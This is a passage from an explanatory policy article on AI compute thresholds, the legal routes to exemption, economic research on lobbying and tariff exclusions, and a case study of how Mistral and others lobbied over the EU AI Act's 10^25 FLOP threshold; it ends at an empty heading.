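# Compute Exemptions, Lobbying by AI Firms, and the Exposure of Officials' Corporate Ties

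## Compute thresholds and the ways a firm can be exempted

A compute threshold is a number in a law or regulation above which a duty applies to an AI model or chip. For models, the number usually refers to training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers). The European Union puts extra duties on the makers of models above 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, starts at 10^26 FLOP. American export controls use limits on chip performance. An exemption is a legal route by which a firm, model, chip or buyer avoids a duty that would otherwise apply. Companies lobby over both the thresholds and the exemptions, and some of the officials who decide on them have private ties to the companies, so the ethics rules for officials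 are part of the same subject.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations the chip performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of the measure from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, one A100 performs 1.9×10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

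Developers can estimate the total before they start. For a dense transformer, the kind of neural network that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The six is the rough number of operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

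Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold at which a developer has extra duties in Europe, but below the 10^26 threshold for a "frontier model" in California.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, accepts either method in its guidelines for model providers. On its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at peak, half of that in practice), the example model needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for twelve weeks. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% either way. This hardly matters for most models, but a firm that reports 8×10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04×10^25, which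 is above the threshold.

Deciding which compute to count is difficult. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. The Commission's general rule is broader. It counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. The parent's compute counts only toward the parent's own total, even if the new model owes much of its ability to the parent.

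### Why lawmakers use it

Lawmakers want to know about a risky model before its release, when most of what they would like to measure isn't available yet. Capability tests require a finished model, and user counts require a launched product. User counts work for the EU's law on very large online platforms, which applies from 45 million monthly users, but they come too late for a model that might be dangerous on its first day. Training compute can be known earlier because developers plan and budget for it before the run begins.

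Training compute is also expensive, which keeps small developers below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic. A university group or young company that can't spend that much can tell without legal advice that it is out of scope.

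Compute thresholds are also harder to cheat than benchmark thresholds. A developer might adjust a model's score on one benchmark without changing much else, but cutting the training compute, with the same methods, makes the model worse. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with the model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect and the errors add up. They propose using the threshold as a first filter to decide which developers the regulator looks at, then using tests of the model to decide most of what those developers must do. This version of the idea seems the easiest to defend. Much of the criticism applies with full force only to laws that rely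 more heavily on the compute threshold.

### Where the number and the danger come apart

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Training methods keep getting more efficient, and developers are getting more and more capability from compute they use after the main training run.

On efficiency, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, two lawyers at the corporate firm Cravath, point to Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind that performed about as well as ordinary transformers with less than a sixth of the training tokens. By the formula above, a sixth of the tokens at the same size means a sixth of the compute. The trend has already produced one reversal at the top of the market: according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's newer flagship took less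 training compute than its predecessor because the company had concentrated on post-training, the refinement that follows the first long run. (Epoch AI, a research group, counts only the final training run here. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more.)

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training refinements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With gains of that size, the model in the worked example, at 3.6×10^25 FLOP, would perform like one trained with 1.8×10^26 to 7.2×10^26 FLOP. That is well above California's threshold, but the model's official count would rise by only about 1%. Heim and Koessler know this and still prefer to count only pre-training, because they think regulators can allow for later gains when they choose the threshold. That works if the gains are stable. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Training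 Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission that Heim co-wrote. They note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, and that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

Inference, the compute used to answer questions, is even harder for a threshold to handle. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the European rule, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's emerging code all attach duties to training and none to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement. *Inference Scaling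 Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason for caution about such figures, which is that gains from inference tend to flatten out, and a GPT-4-level model run with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Still, computing is shifting toward inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. Nobody has a good fix, because a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know before release.

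Some models are worrying even below the general compute thresholds. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could and should use its power to individually designate a biological model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The 2023 American executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This is a sensible approach, but it only covers dangers that someone has already anticipated.

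The same fixed threshold also covers too many models. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes about twenty months to go from 10^25 to 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Many of those will be ordinary products by then. There are reasonable arguments for lowering a threshold, because a given amount of compute yields a more capable model each year, and for raising it, because regulators have limited staff and society gets used to what older models can do. Erben and colleagues would target the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time instead of a constant level of capability.

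Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for governing AI through compute, concedes that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it describes. This evidence suggests that a compute threshold is a decent way to spot the largest new training runs but a poor way to define a dangerous model. A legislature that adopts one anyway has to provide for models that are wrongly included and models that are wrongly left out. European law does this openly by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold and letting a firm above it argue for an exemption. These provisions are reasonable, but they give officials discretion, and most of what is worth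 lobbying for depends on that discretion.

### The forms of exemption

Some exemptions are general rules, and others are granted to a single applicant. US export law has both kinds, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on them. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, while an individual licence is BIS's approval of a single application.

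| Form | Example | Who decides | Published reasons | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | A line moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Legislature, or an agency with delegated power | Usually, alongside the rule | Governments and directly affected firms, in court |
| Added revenue or cost test | Heavier duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Legislature | Sometimes, in findings or committee papers | Affected firms, mostly on constitutional grounds |
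| Exemption for a class | Open-source models; models that only transcribe speech | Legislature or agency writes it, and the firm applies it to itself | For the rule, yes; for the firm's own reading of it, no | The regulator, if it notices |
| Licence exception | Chips of a certain performance may go to listed countries | BIS, by rule | Yes, with the rule | Very few people, on narrow grounds |
| Individual licence | One exporter may ship chips to one named buyer | BIS, with other departments | No | The applicant, by appeal inside the agency |
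| Decision not to enforce | A regulator lets a late notification pass without a fine | Regulator or prosecutor | Rarely | Almost nobody |

Decisions further down the table are narrower and leave fewer records. But a general rule can also benefit a particular firm. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would completely exempt the model in the worked example, and the amendment would not have to mention its developer.

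Some laws and bills add a revenue or cost test to a compute threshold. California, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, applies basic duties to every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP and heavier ones only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Two firms could therefore train identical models and have different duties. The revenue test protects small companies, as intended, but it also spares a laboratory with billions from investors and little revenue from the heavier duties. A version of New York's frontier-model bill (S6953-B) instead tested whether the compute had cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, so this test would have raised the effective threshold by about 40% immediately, and further each time computing got cheaper. The bill also covered models distilled from a covered model, whereas the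 Commission's counting method ignores the parent model's compute in such cases.

Developers mostly assess for themselves whether a class exemption applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is presumed to be "general-purpose" and must meet a set of basic duties. A model that can competently do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is out of scope even at 10^24 FLOP. Open-source models can be exempt from certain duties if they meet conditions on licensing, monetisation and publication of the parameters. In practice, the developer's own lawyer is the first to judge whether a model qualifies for an exemption, and if the lawyer interprets the rules generously, there may be no official decision for outsiders to read.

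A firm above the European 10^25 threshold can also ask for an individual exemption. It must notify the Commission, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The firm must provide the evidence, and promises of safety measures do not count, because the Commission considers that a model whose risk needs managing still poses that risk. Before refusing, the Commission sends the firm a draft of the decision and allows the firm to see its file. It gives reasons whether it grants or refuses the exemption. The firm's duties continue while the Commission decides, so it has no incentive to argue just to delay them.

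Export licensing is more closed. BIS publishes its licence exceptions as rules, but Congress has exempted export controls from most requirements to invite public comment and from most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Individual applications are confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. There is good reason for this secrecy, since an application describes a company's customers and sometimes the government's intelligence about them. But it also means that rivals, journalists and the public may never learn that BIS granted a licence, or why.

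Of the ways a firm can be exempted, non-enforcement leaves the least record. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to act against a violator. The European rules also allow discretion, since a provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold "may be fined". This discretion is different from a delay that the legislature wrote openly into the statute. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but fines for their providers only from August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has since been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,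 so any leniency from now on is the Commission's own choice.

Under these rules, nearly every right to contest a decision belongs to firms that want to be exempted, and hardly any to people who think a firm should have remained covered. The closest thing to an exception is the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, which can formally alert the Commission to a model the Commission has missed.

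### Lobbying, and the ties that officials have

Lobbying is the attempt to influence a public decision through contact with the people who make it. Companies, charities, universities and trade unions all lobby. The stage at which lobbying happens depends on the form of exemption. Thresholds and revenue tests are set during drafting, when legislators' staff need workable wording and firms readily supply it. Agencies' rules and guidelines often go through a public consultation, but licences and enforcement have no such stage, so private meetings matter more there. Campaign money, given to elected politicians or spent on advertisements for and against them, affects who writes the next bill. Hiring works more slowly. A former official brings a company contacts and knowledge of how the agency makes decisions, while an official who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to treat it leniently.

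Some of this industry input is useful. Erben and colleagues admit that much of their guidance to the Commission rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because DeepSeek was the only leading developer of reasoning models that had published details of its training. A regulator who refused to talk to the industry would have to set the threshold without much of the relevant information. Some lobbying is also done openly, where anyone can read and dispute the reasoning. A typical example in Germany's public lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports compute as an imperfect measure "for now" and asks for a capability-based alternative. Consultation can also change a threshold. The one for "general-purpose" models rose from 10^22 FLOP in the Commission's draft to 10^23 in the final text after public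 consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission explained in a footnote that the smaller models among its earlier examples were non-commercial research projects, which it decided were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Companies may well have asked for the change, but outsiders can check the stated reason either way.

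One way to tell supplying information from buying favour is to ask what moved the official. If a firm shows that a proposed threshold would burden harmless research models, the official has learned something that a competitor can test. If the official grants an exemption in return for a donation, a job or a business deal, the official has gained a benefit without learning anything. Much real lobbying falls in between. A donor gets a meeting that a critic doesn't, and says only true things there but leaves some out. Enough meetings like that can produce regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry's interests at the expense of the public's. Capture can happen without a bribe or a dishonest official if everyone the official talks to works in the same industry.

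A conflict of interest is a private interest that could improperly influence an official's decision, whether or not it does. An official who owns shares in a chip maker and rules on chip exports has a conflict even if every ruling is correct, so saying that the conflict exists does not accuse the official of corruption.

The public sometimes learns of such ties from official filings and sometimes from insiders. A leak is the unauthorised disclosure of non-public government information, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing, through official channels or outside them. An employee who reports an improper licence to the agency's inspector general is a whistleblower but not a leaker, while an aide who passes a confidential memo to a reporter to damage a rival is only a leaker. A disclosure can also be both, as when an official gives a newspaper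 secret evidence of a corrupt exemption. Erben and colleagues recommend protected whistleblowing channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies, as one of the few ways to find out about a large undeclared training run.

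## What studies of earlier exemptions found about lobbying

Companies sought exemptions from governments long before the AI industry existed, and economists and political scientists have studied how they got them. Much of this work draws on two theories. One holds that an industry buys favourable rules from politicians, and the other that lobbyists give free help to politicians who already agree with them. Researchers can partly test these theories using a large set of tariff decisions from Donald Trump's first term.

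### Buying rules or helping friends

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can use those powers to raise its profits, for example by keeping out new competitors. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. Voters rarely stop the deal, because each loses too little to make it worth studying. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Refiners could have asked for a cash subsidy instead, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner.

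This suggests that exemptions will go to firms that can offer votes and money, and that those firms will prefer exemptions their rivals can't share. Stigler also guessed that concentrated industries can put more resources into such campaigns. But the largest firms don't always do best. The smallest refiners got oil quotas worth 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for small AI developers would therefore fit Stigler's theory, but the theory is hard to test because a legislature that sincerely wanted to spare small companies the paperwork might pass the same exemption.

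Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now cite it for that idea. As Stigler expected, states in the 1930s set looser weight limits on trucks where railways carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks, but his figures on occupational licensing were weak, as he admitted. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later says he "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is easier to accept. It holds that a rule can make drugs or banks safer and still favour large firms, because they can bear its costs more easily.

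In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) set out to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on lawmakers who already agree with them. If lobbyists bought votes or changed minds, they should concentrate on undecided lawmakers. Their donations also look too small to buy votes. According to one study discussed in the paper, farm groups won votes by raising their donations by just $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during debate on the 1990 one.

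Their explanation is that lawmakers are short of time. A senator who favours looser rules on chip exports also cares about hospitals and roads, but the senator's staff can't work on everything. A lobbyist who specialises in exports can supply research, draft amendments and count likely votes. Suppose the office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 20 of them on exports. In Hall and Deardorff's model, if the lobbyist hands over finished work that saves ten hours, the office divides those hours as it divides the rest of its time, so only two go to exports. If the lobbyist matches every hour the office spends on exports, all of the help goes to exports. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is mostly matching, since a draft amendment is useless until the lawmaker's own staff work on it.

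It follows that lobbyists should help their strongest allies most, especially powerful ones such as committee chairs, and should court the undecided mainly before a close public vote. A charity with good research and no campaign money can get lawmakers to listen too. But companies can afford to provide far more help, so lawmakers end up working harder on companies' problems even if nobody has bribed them or changed their minds. Hall and Miler extended the theory to lawmakers who challenge an agency's decision, which is closer to the way many exemptions come about. Such challenges take a lot of work and bring a lawmaker little reward, so outside help matters.

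Both theories predict that firms with money have an advantage, but they differ more over the effect of donating to the losing party. A firm's past donations to that party might harm a good application if politicians reward their supporters, but shouldn't if lobbying works by supplying help and information.

### Exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods

From July 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in four rounds, which eventually covered about $550 billion of imports a year at an average rate of about 20%. An importer could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade office, to exclude a product. USTR said it would consider whether the tariff severely harmed American interests, whether the importer could buy the product outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. USTR made these decisions itself,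 without a vote in Congress. An exclusion lasted a year and covered everyone who imported the product, so the applicant's competitors also benefited.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected data on all 52,747 requests and analysed the 7,015 from publicly traded companies for which they had financial data. USTR approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. The researchers measured political ties by each firm's lobbying spending in the 2016 election cycle and the donations of its political action committee, a fund that gathers money from a company's employees and shareholders and gives it to candidates. They divided both by the firm's assets so that size alone would not make a firm look well connected.

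| Political spending per $1 million of assets | Average, approved requests | Average, rejected requests | Estimated change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | $3.80 | $1.70 | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | $0.31 | $0.57 | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | $6.76 | $4.73 | +2.15 percentage points |

The last column gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of spending, after adjusting for the firm's finances and industry, the type of product and USTR's stated criteria. For Republican donations, one standard deviation is about $6 per million dollars of assets, or roughly $44,000 for a typical firm in the sample. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending, USTR would have approved 928 of the requests instead of 1,022. The difference of 94 is net, since some firms lost exclusions because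 of their donations.

The cause is harder to establish. Firms made the donations about two years before the tariffs, and share prices fell when the administration announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors had not expected them. So firms probably didn't donate in order to get exclusions. The donation results hold when Fotak and colleagues adjust for differences between states or for a firm's number of employees, or leave out the industries that give most to Republicans. The lobbying result stays positive but loses statistical significance once they adjust for differences between states.

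Fotak and colleagues interpret the pattern as a quid pro quo between firms and politicians, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Favouritism seems a better explanation, since officials may have treated known supporters well and known opponents badly without having agreed anything with either. The paper's best evidence for an exchange is the penalty for Democratic donors, who presumably had as much to tell USTR about their supply chains as anyone else. That penalty is hard to explain by information alone. But firms could hardly have donated in 2016 in return for exclusions from tariffs that nobody expected. The price would also be implausibly low. An approval added about $51 million to the median applicant's market value, so $44,000 in donations would have bought an expected gain of about $2 million on a single request, and the average firm filed nearly twenty.

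Fotak and colleagues report that products in "Made in China 2025", China's plan for high-tech industry, were 67 percentage points less likely to win an exclusion, and that requests for them almost never succeeded. Yet in their own summary figures, these products make up 62% of the approved requests and 35% of the rejected ones. These findings can't both be right, so their conclusion that strategic importance to China mattered more than anything else is unreliable. But their donation estimates hardly change when they leave out USTR's criteria.

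Fotak and colleagues also looked at exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of the same year. The Commerce Department handled these requests and posted them publicly, anyone could object, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Among 14,671 requests from listed firms, neither donations nor lobbying had any detectable relation to approval. Fotak and colleagues credit the openness and oversight. They may be right, but the department approved nearly 89% of these requests, so firms had much less to gain from donating or lobbying. An older study offers some support for letting rivals object. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, studied tariff suspensions that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006, and found that a suspension was less likely to pass when other firms opposed it.

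All the evidence on the China tariffs comes from one administration. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers said they were only then obtaining data on the relatively few exclusions the Biden administration processed.

### What a connection is worth

Firms also had a better chance of an exclusion if they hired lobbyists who had worked in the Trump administration or later joined it. Fotak and colleagues found no such advantage for firms with former government employees on their boards. The lobbyists' ties to the administration may not explain their advantage, though, because people who get jobs in an administration may simply be good at lobbying.

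Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the effect of lobbyists' connections from that of their skill by studying what happened when a senator retired, lost an election or died. Lobbyists who had once worked for that senator immediately lost a connection but kept their knowledge, and their revenue fell by 24%.

The data came from the reports that American lobbying firms filed every six months between 1998 and 2008. The comparison group was mainly other lobbyists who had worked for politicians of the same party and chamber and whose former employers stayed in office. The pattern is convincing, even though only 88 lobbyists saw the senator they had worked for leave office in this period. Their revenue showed no clear decline before the senator left, dropped within six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later. The median former aide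 lost about $182,000 a year, a figure that counts the full value of every contract the lobbyist worked on, not salary. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that the drop was larger if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee (36%) or the Appropriations Committee (31%), both of which deal with the budget. Lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither had no measurable loss.

Clients evidently pay for access to powerful people. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues take this as evidence against theories in which lobbyists mainly supply expertise, including Hall and Deardorff's. That conclusion seems a little too strong. Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to concentrate on powerful committee members, and free research doesn't help a senator whose staff don't trust the person offering it. A former aide may be valuable partly because the office will accept their help. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues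 also have no direct evidence that clients got better laws for their money. They infer that clients expected better laws because the clients kept paying.

### Research on AI, and what carries over

There is still little research on AI lobbying. In an early interview study, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts how AI companies influence policy. Interviews can reveal channels of influence that no public register covers, but they can't measure how often each one works.

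Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 possible rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. One concern they examined was "information capture", in which an industry gains control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical material it submits. They found little sign of it. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. All groups cited their own work, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

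A citation count is useful, but it measures only what commenters supplied and doesn't show what changed an official's mind. A company that describes unpublished tests of its own model may have no source to cite, even though the regulator can't get that information anywhere else. Comments may also matter less than they appear to. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. And if Hall and Deardorff are right, much of the help that matters goes to allies privately and never appears in public comments.

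*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists general reasons to expect capture in AI, namely fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few hands. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other interests, from lawyers to the healthcare industry, could try to sway a central AI regulator. This is a fair reply to Stigler, but it applies less to exemptions, because a company that never asks for a barrier against its rivals may still ask to be exempted from a rule.

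Of the earlier exemptions, the China tariff exclusions most resemble chip export licences. In both cases an executive agency decides individual requests without a vote in Congress, and one approval can be worth a great deal. But licence applications are normally confidential, so rivals can't object to them. Firms may also have a stronger incentive to lobby for licences, because a licence goes to one exporter, whereas a tariff exclusion also helped the applicant's competitors. The Commerce Department runs chip licensing and also ran the steel and aluminium exclusion process, where it had a good record. If politics stayed out of that process because requests were public and rivals could object, the record is weak evidence that politics will stay out of chip licensing.

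The effect sizes from these studies can't be applied to AI. Fotak and colleagues could detect a difference of four percentage points because they had thousands of similar decisions. AI has only a handful of leading chip designers and model developers, and the decisions that matter most to them are few and unlike one another. If a company makes a large donation and then gets a favourable rule, the cause could be favouritism, a good argument or coincidence, and researchers can't use a regression to tell which. A former Senate aide may also be less valuable to the biggest AI firms, whose chief executives can probably get a meeting without one. So the evidence on AI exemptions has to come mostly from individual cases, such as how a draft changed after a meeting and what reasons officials gave for the change.

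## The European Union's compute threshold, 2023 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act is a good first case because several of its drafts are public, so anyone can compare them with what companies asked for. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It set requirements for software that sorts job applications, for example, but not for the general models such software might run on. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, this looked like a gap. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the Act, which added an article on "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The article had no compute threshold, so the same requirements applied to every foundation model, whatever its size.

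### From every model to 10^25

The Parliament had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy objected and in a joint paper that November asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would sign codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, but would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself.

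Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023, in a session that lasted 36 hours, and kept the tiers. Every "general-purpose" model would have duties on documentation and copyright, and models with "systemic risk" further duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The law would presume systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. At the time, the Commission thought this covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold was therefore close to the top of the market in 2023, and almost every European developer was below it.

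### Mistral's case and its critics

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, was the best-known opponent of rules for models. In a public statement in November 2023, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act had begun as a product-safety law and should stay one. He compared a general model to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware but not C. If sellers of finished applications had to prove that their products were safe, he argued, they would demand models they could control, and developers would compete to supply them.

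Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral, was still making this case in May 2026, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the hearing transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O said it made no sense to regulate a model based on its power when one customer might use it to study clouds and another to recommend cat videos. He said Mistral had raised enough money to cope with the rules, but smaller companies would spend theirs on lawyers and compliance staff. He also said Europe can defend its values only if it has companies able to compete with the American ones, because regulation always comes too late.

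Mistral had another reason to object, since it had published the parameters of its first model for anyone to download. A developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so a duty that assumes continuing control is harder for it to meet than for a company that runs its model on its own servers.

The case for regulating uses is strong where a product has an identifiable seller and a predictable purpose, but weaker elsewhere. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or repair a fault in the model, so rules for applications alone would give it duties that only its supplier could fulfil. A criminal who uses a general model to plan a cyberattack isn't selling a product. When O said that nobody regulates hammers, only hitting people with them, Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament questioning O, replied that a hammer doesn't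 decide where it strikes.

Critics mostly complain about access. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Mistral had 22 employees and was barely two months old when it met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. President Emmanuel Macron hosted Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, for dinner. Dust's founder later marvelled at telling the state something one week and hearing it announced the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked the government to regulate applications but not models, which became the German position.

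Aleph Alpha and Mistral were not the only companies lobbying. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. But the two start-ups, unlike Google, could offer governments the prospect of a European industry independent of America.

That is why Mistral's dealings with Microsoft caused so much anger. In February 2024, after the governments had approved the Act, the two companies announced a partnership in which Microsoft invested €15 million and offered Mistral's models on its cloud. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating the deal while it lobbied to soften the law. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote that people involved in the negotiations over the Act had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end. Green members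 of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

The overlap in time doesn't show that it had. Mistral had its own obvious interest in lighter rules, and €15 million was a small part of its funding. One of its founders told the same Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2026 that Europe can't compete in AI without relying on foreign suppliers, though it can improve its bargaining position. This view is reasonable, but it differs from the argument made for a "sovereign" industry in 2023. Governments that were about to spare Mistral from stricter rules for the sake of independence from American companies would have wanted to know that it was negotiating with an American company.

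The French state also owned part of Mistral while negotiating the company's duties. The public investment bank BPI took part in Mistral's €100 million first funding round in June 2023 and in the next one, but would not disclose how much it had invested, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

### What the drafts show

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the start-ups and Big Tech "successfully captured" the process and that most of the Parliament's binding obligations disappeared. Readers can partly check this by comparing the Parliament's text with the final Act.

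| Subject | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Change in Mistral's favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | Every foundation model | Only models with systemic risk | Yes |
| Open-source models | Same duties as other models | Excused from some documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk | Yes |
| Registration | Every foundation model, in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk only | Yes |
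| Training data | Generative models: summary of copyrighted material | Every general-purpose model: summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy | No |
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Binding, with fines | No |

The Act clearly became lighter for a company of Mistral's size. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said "a lot of work" near the end had brought significant improvements. But checks on fundamental rights survive for the most advanced models, so the campaigners go too far in saying that only transparency rules remain. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of these models must address threats to those rights, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. The companies also lost some of what they wanted. Mensch objected that the Act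 might force Mistral to reveal business secrets, yet the duty to describe training data grew. The codes of conduct proposed in the joint paper became codes of practice, which developers may use to show that they comply with binding law. Macron complained publicly about the deal within days.

It is harder to say how much of the change the lobbying caused. Spain had proposed tiers in October, a month before the joint paper, and France, Germany and Italy were trying to remove them. Mistral's allies had therefore resisted the compromise threshold that ended up sparing it. The lobbying is more likely to have produced the open-source exemption, since the Parliament had expressly refused one for foundation models. But Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profit groups had also campaigned for more lenient treatment of open models since the summer.

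Lobbying probably narrowed the Act, mainly by giving two governments that already wanted national AI champions a detailed case to take to Brussels. This is close to Hall and Deardorff's account, in which lobbyists help their allies do more. "Capture" is too strong a word, because the firms that supposedly captured the law spent the next two years trying to change it.

### Cédric O

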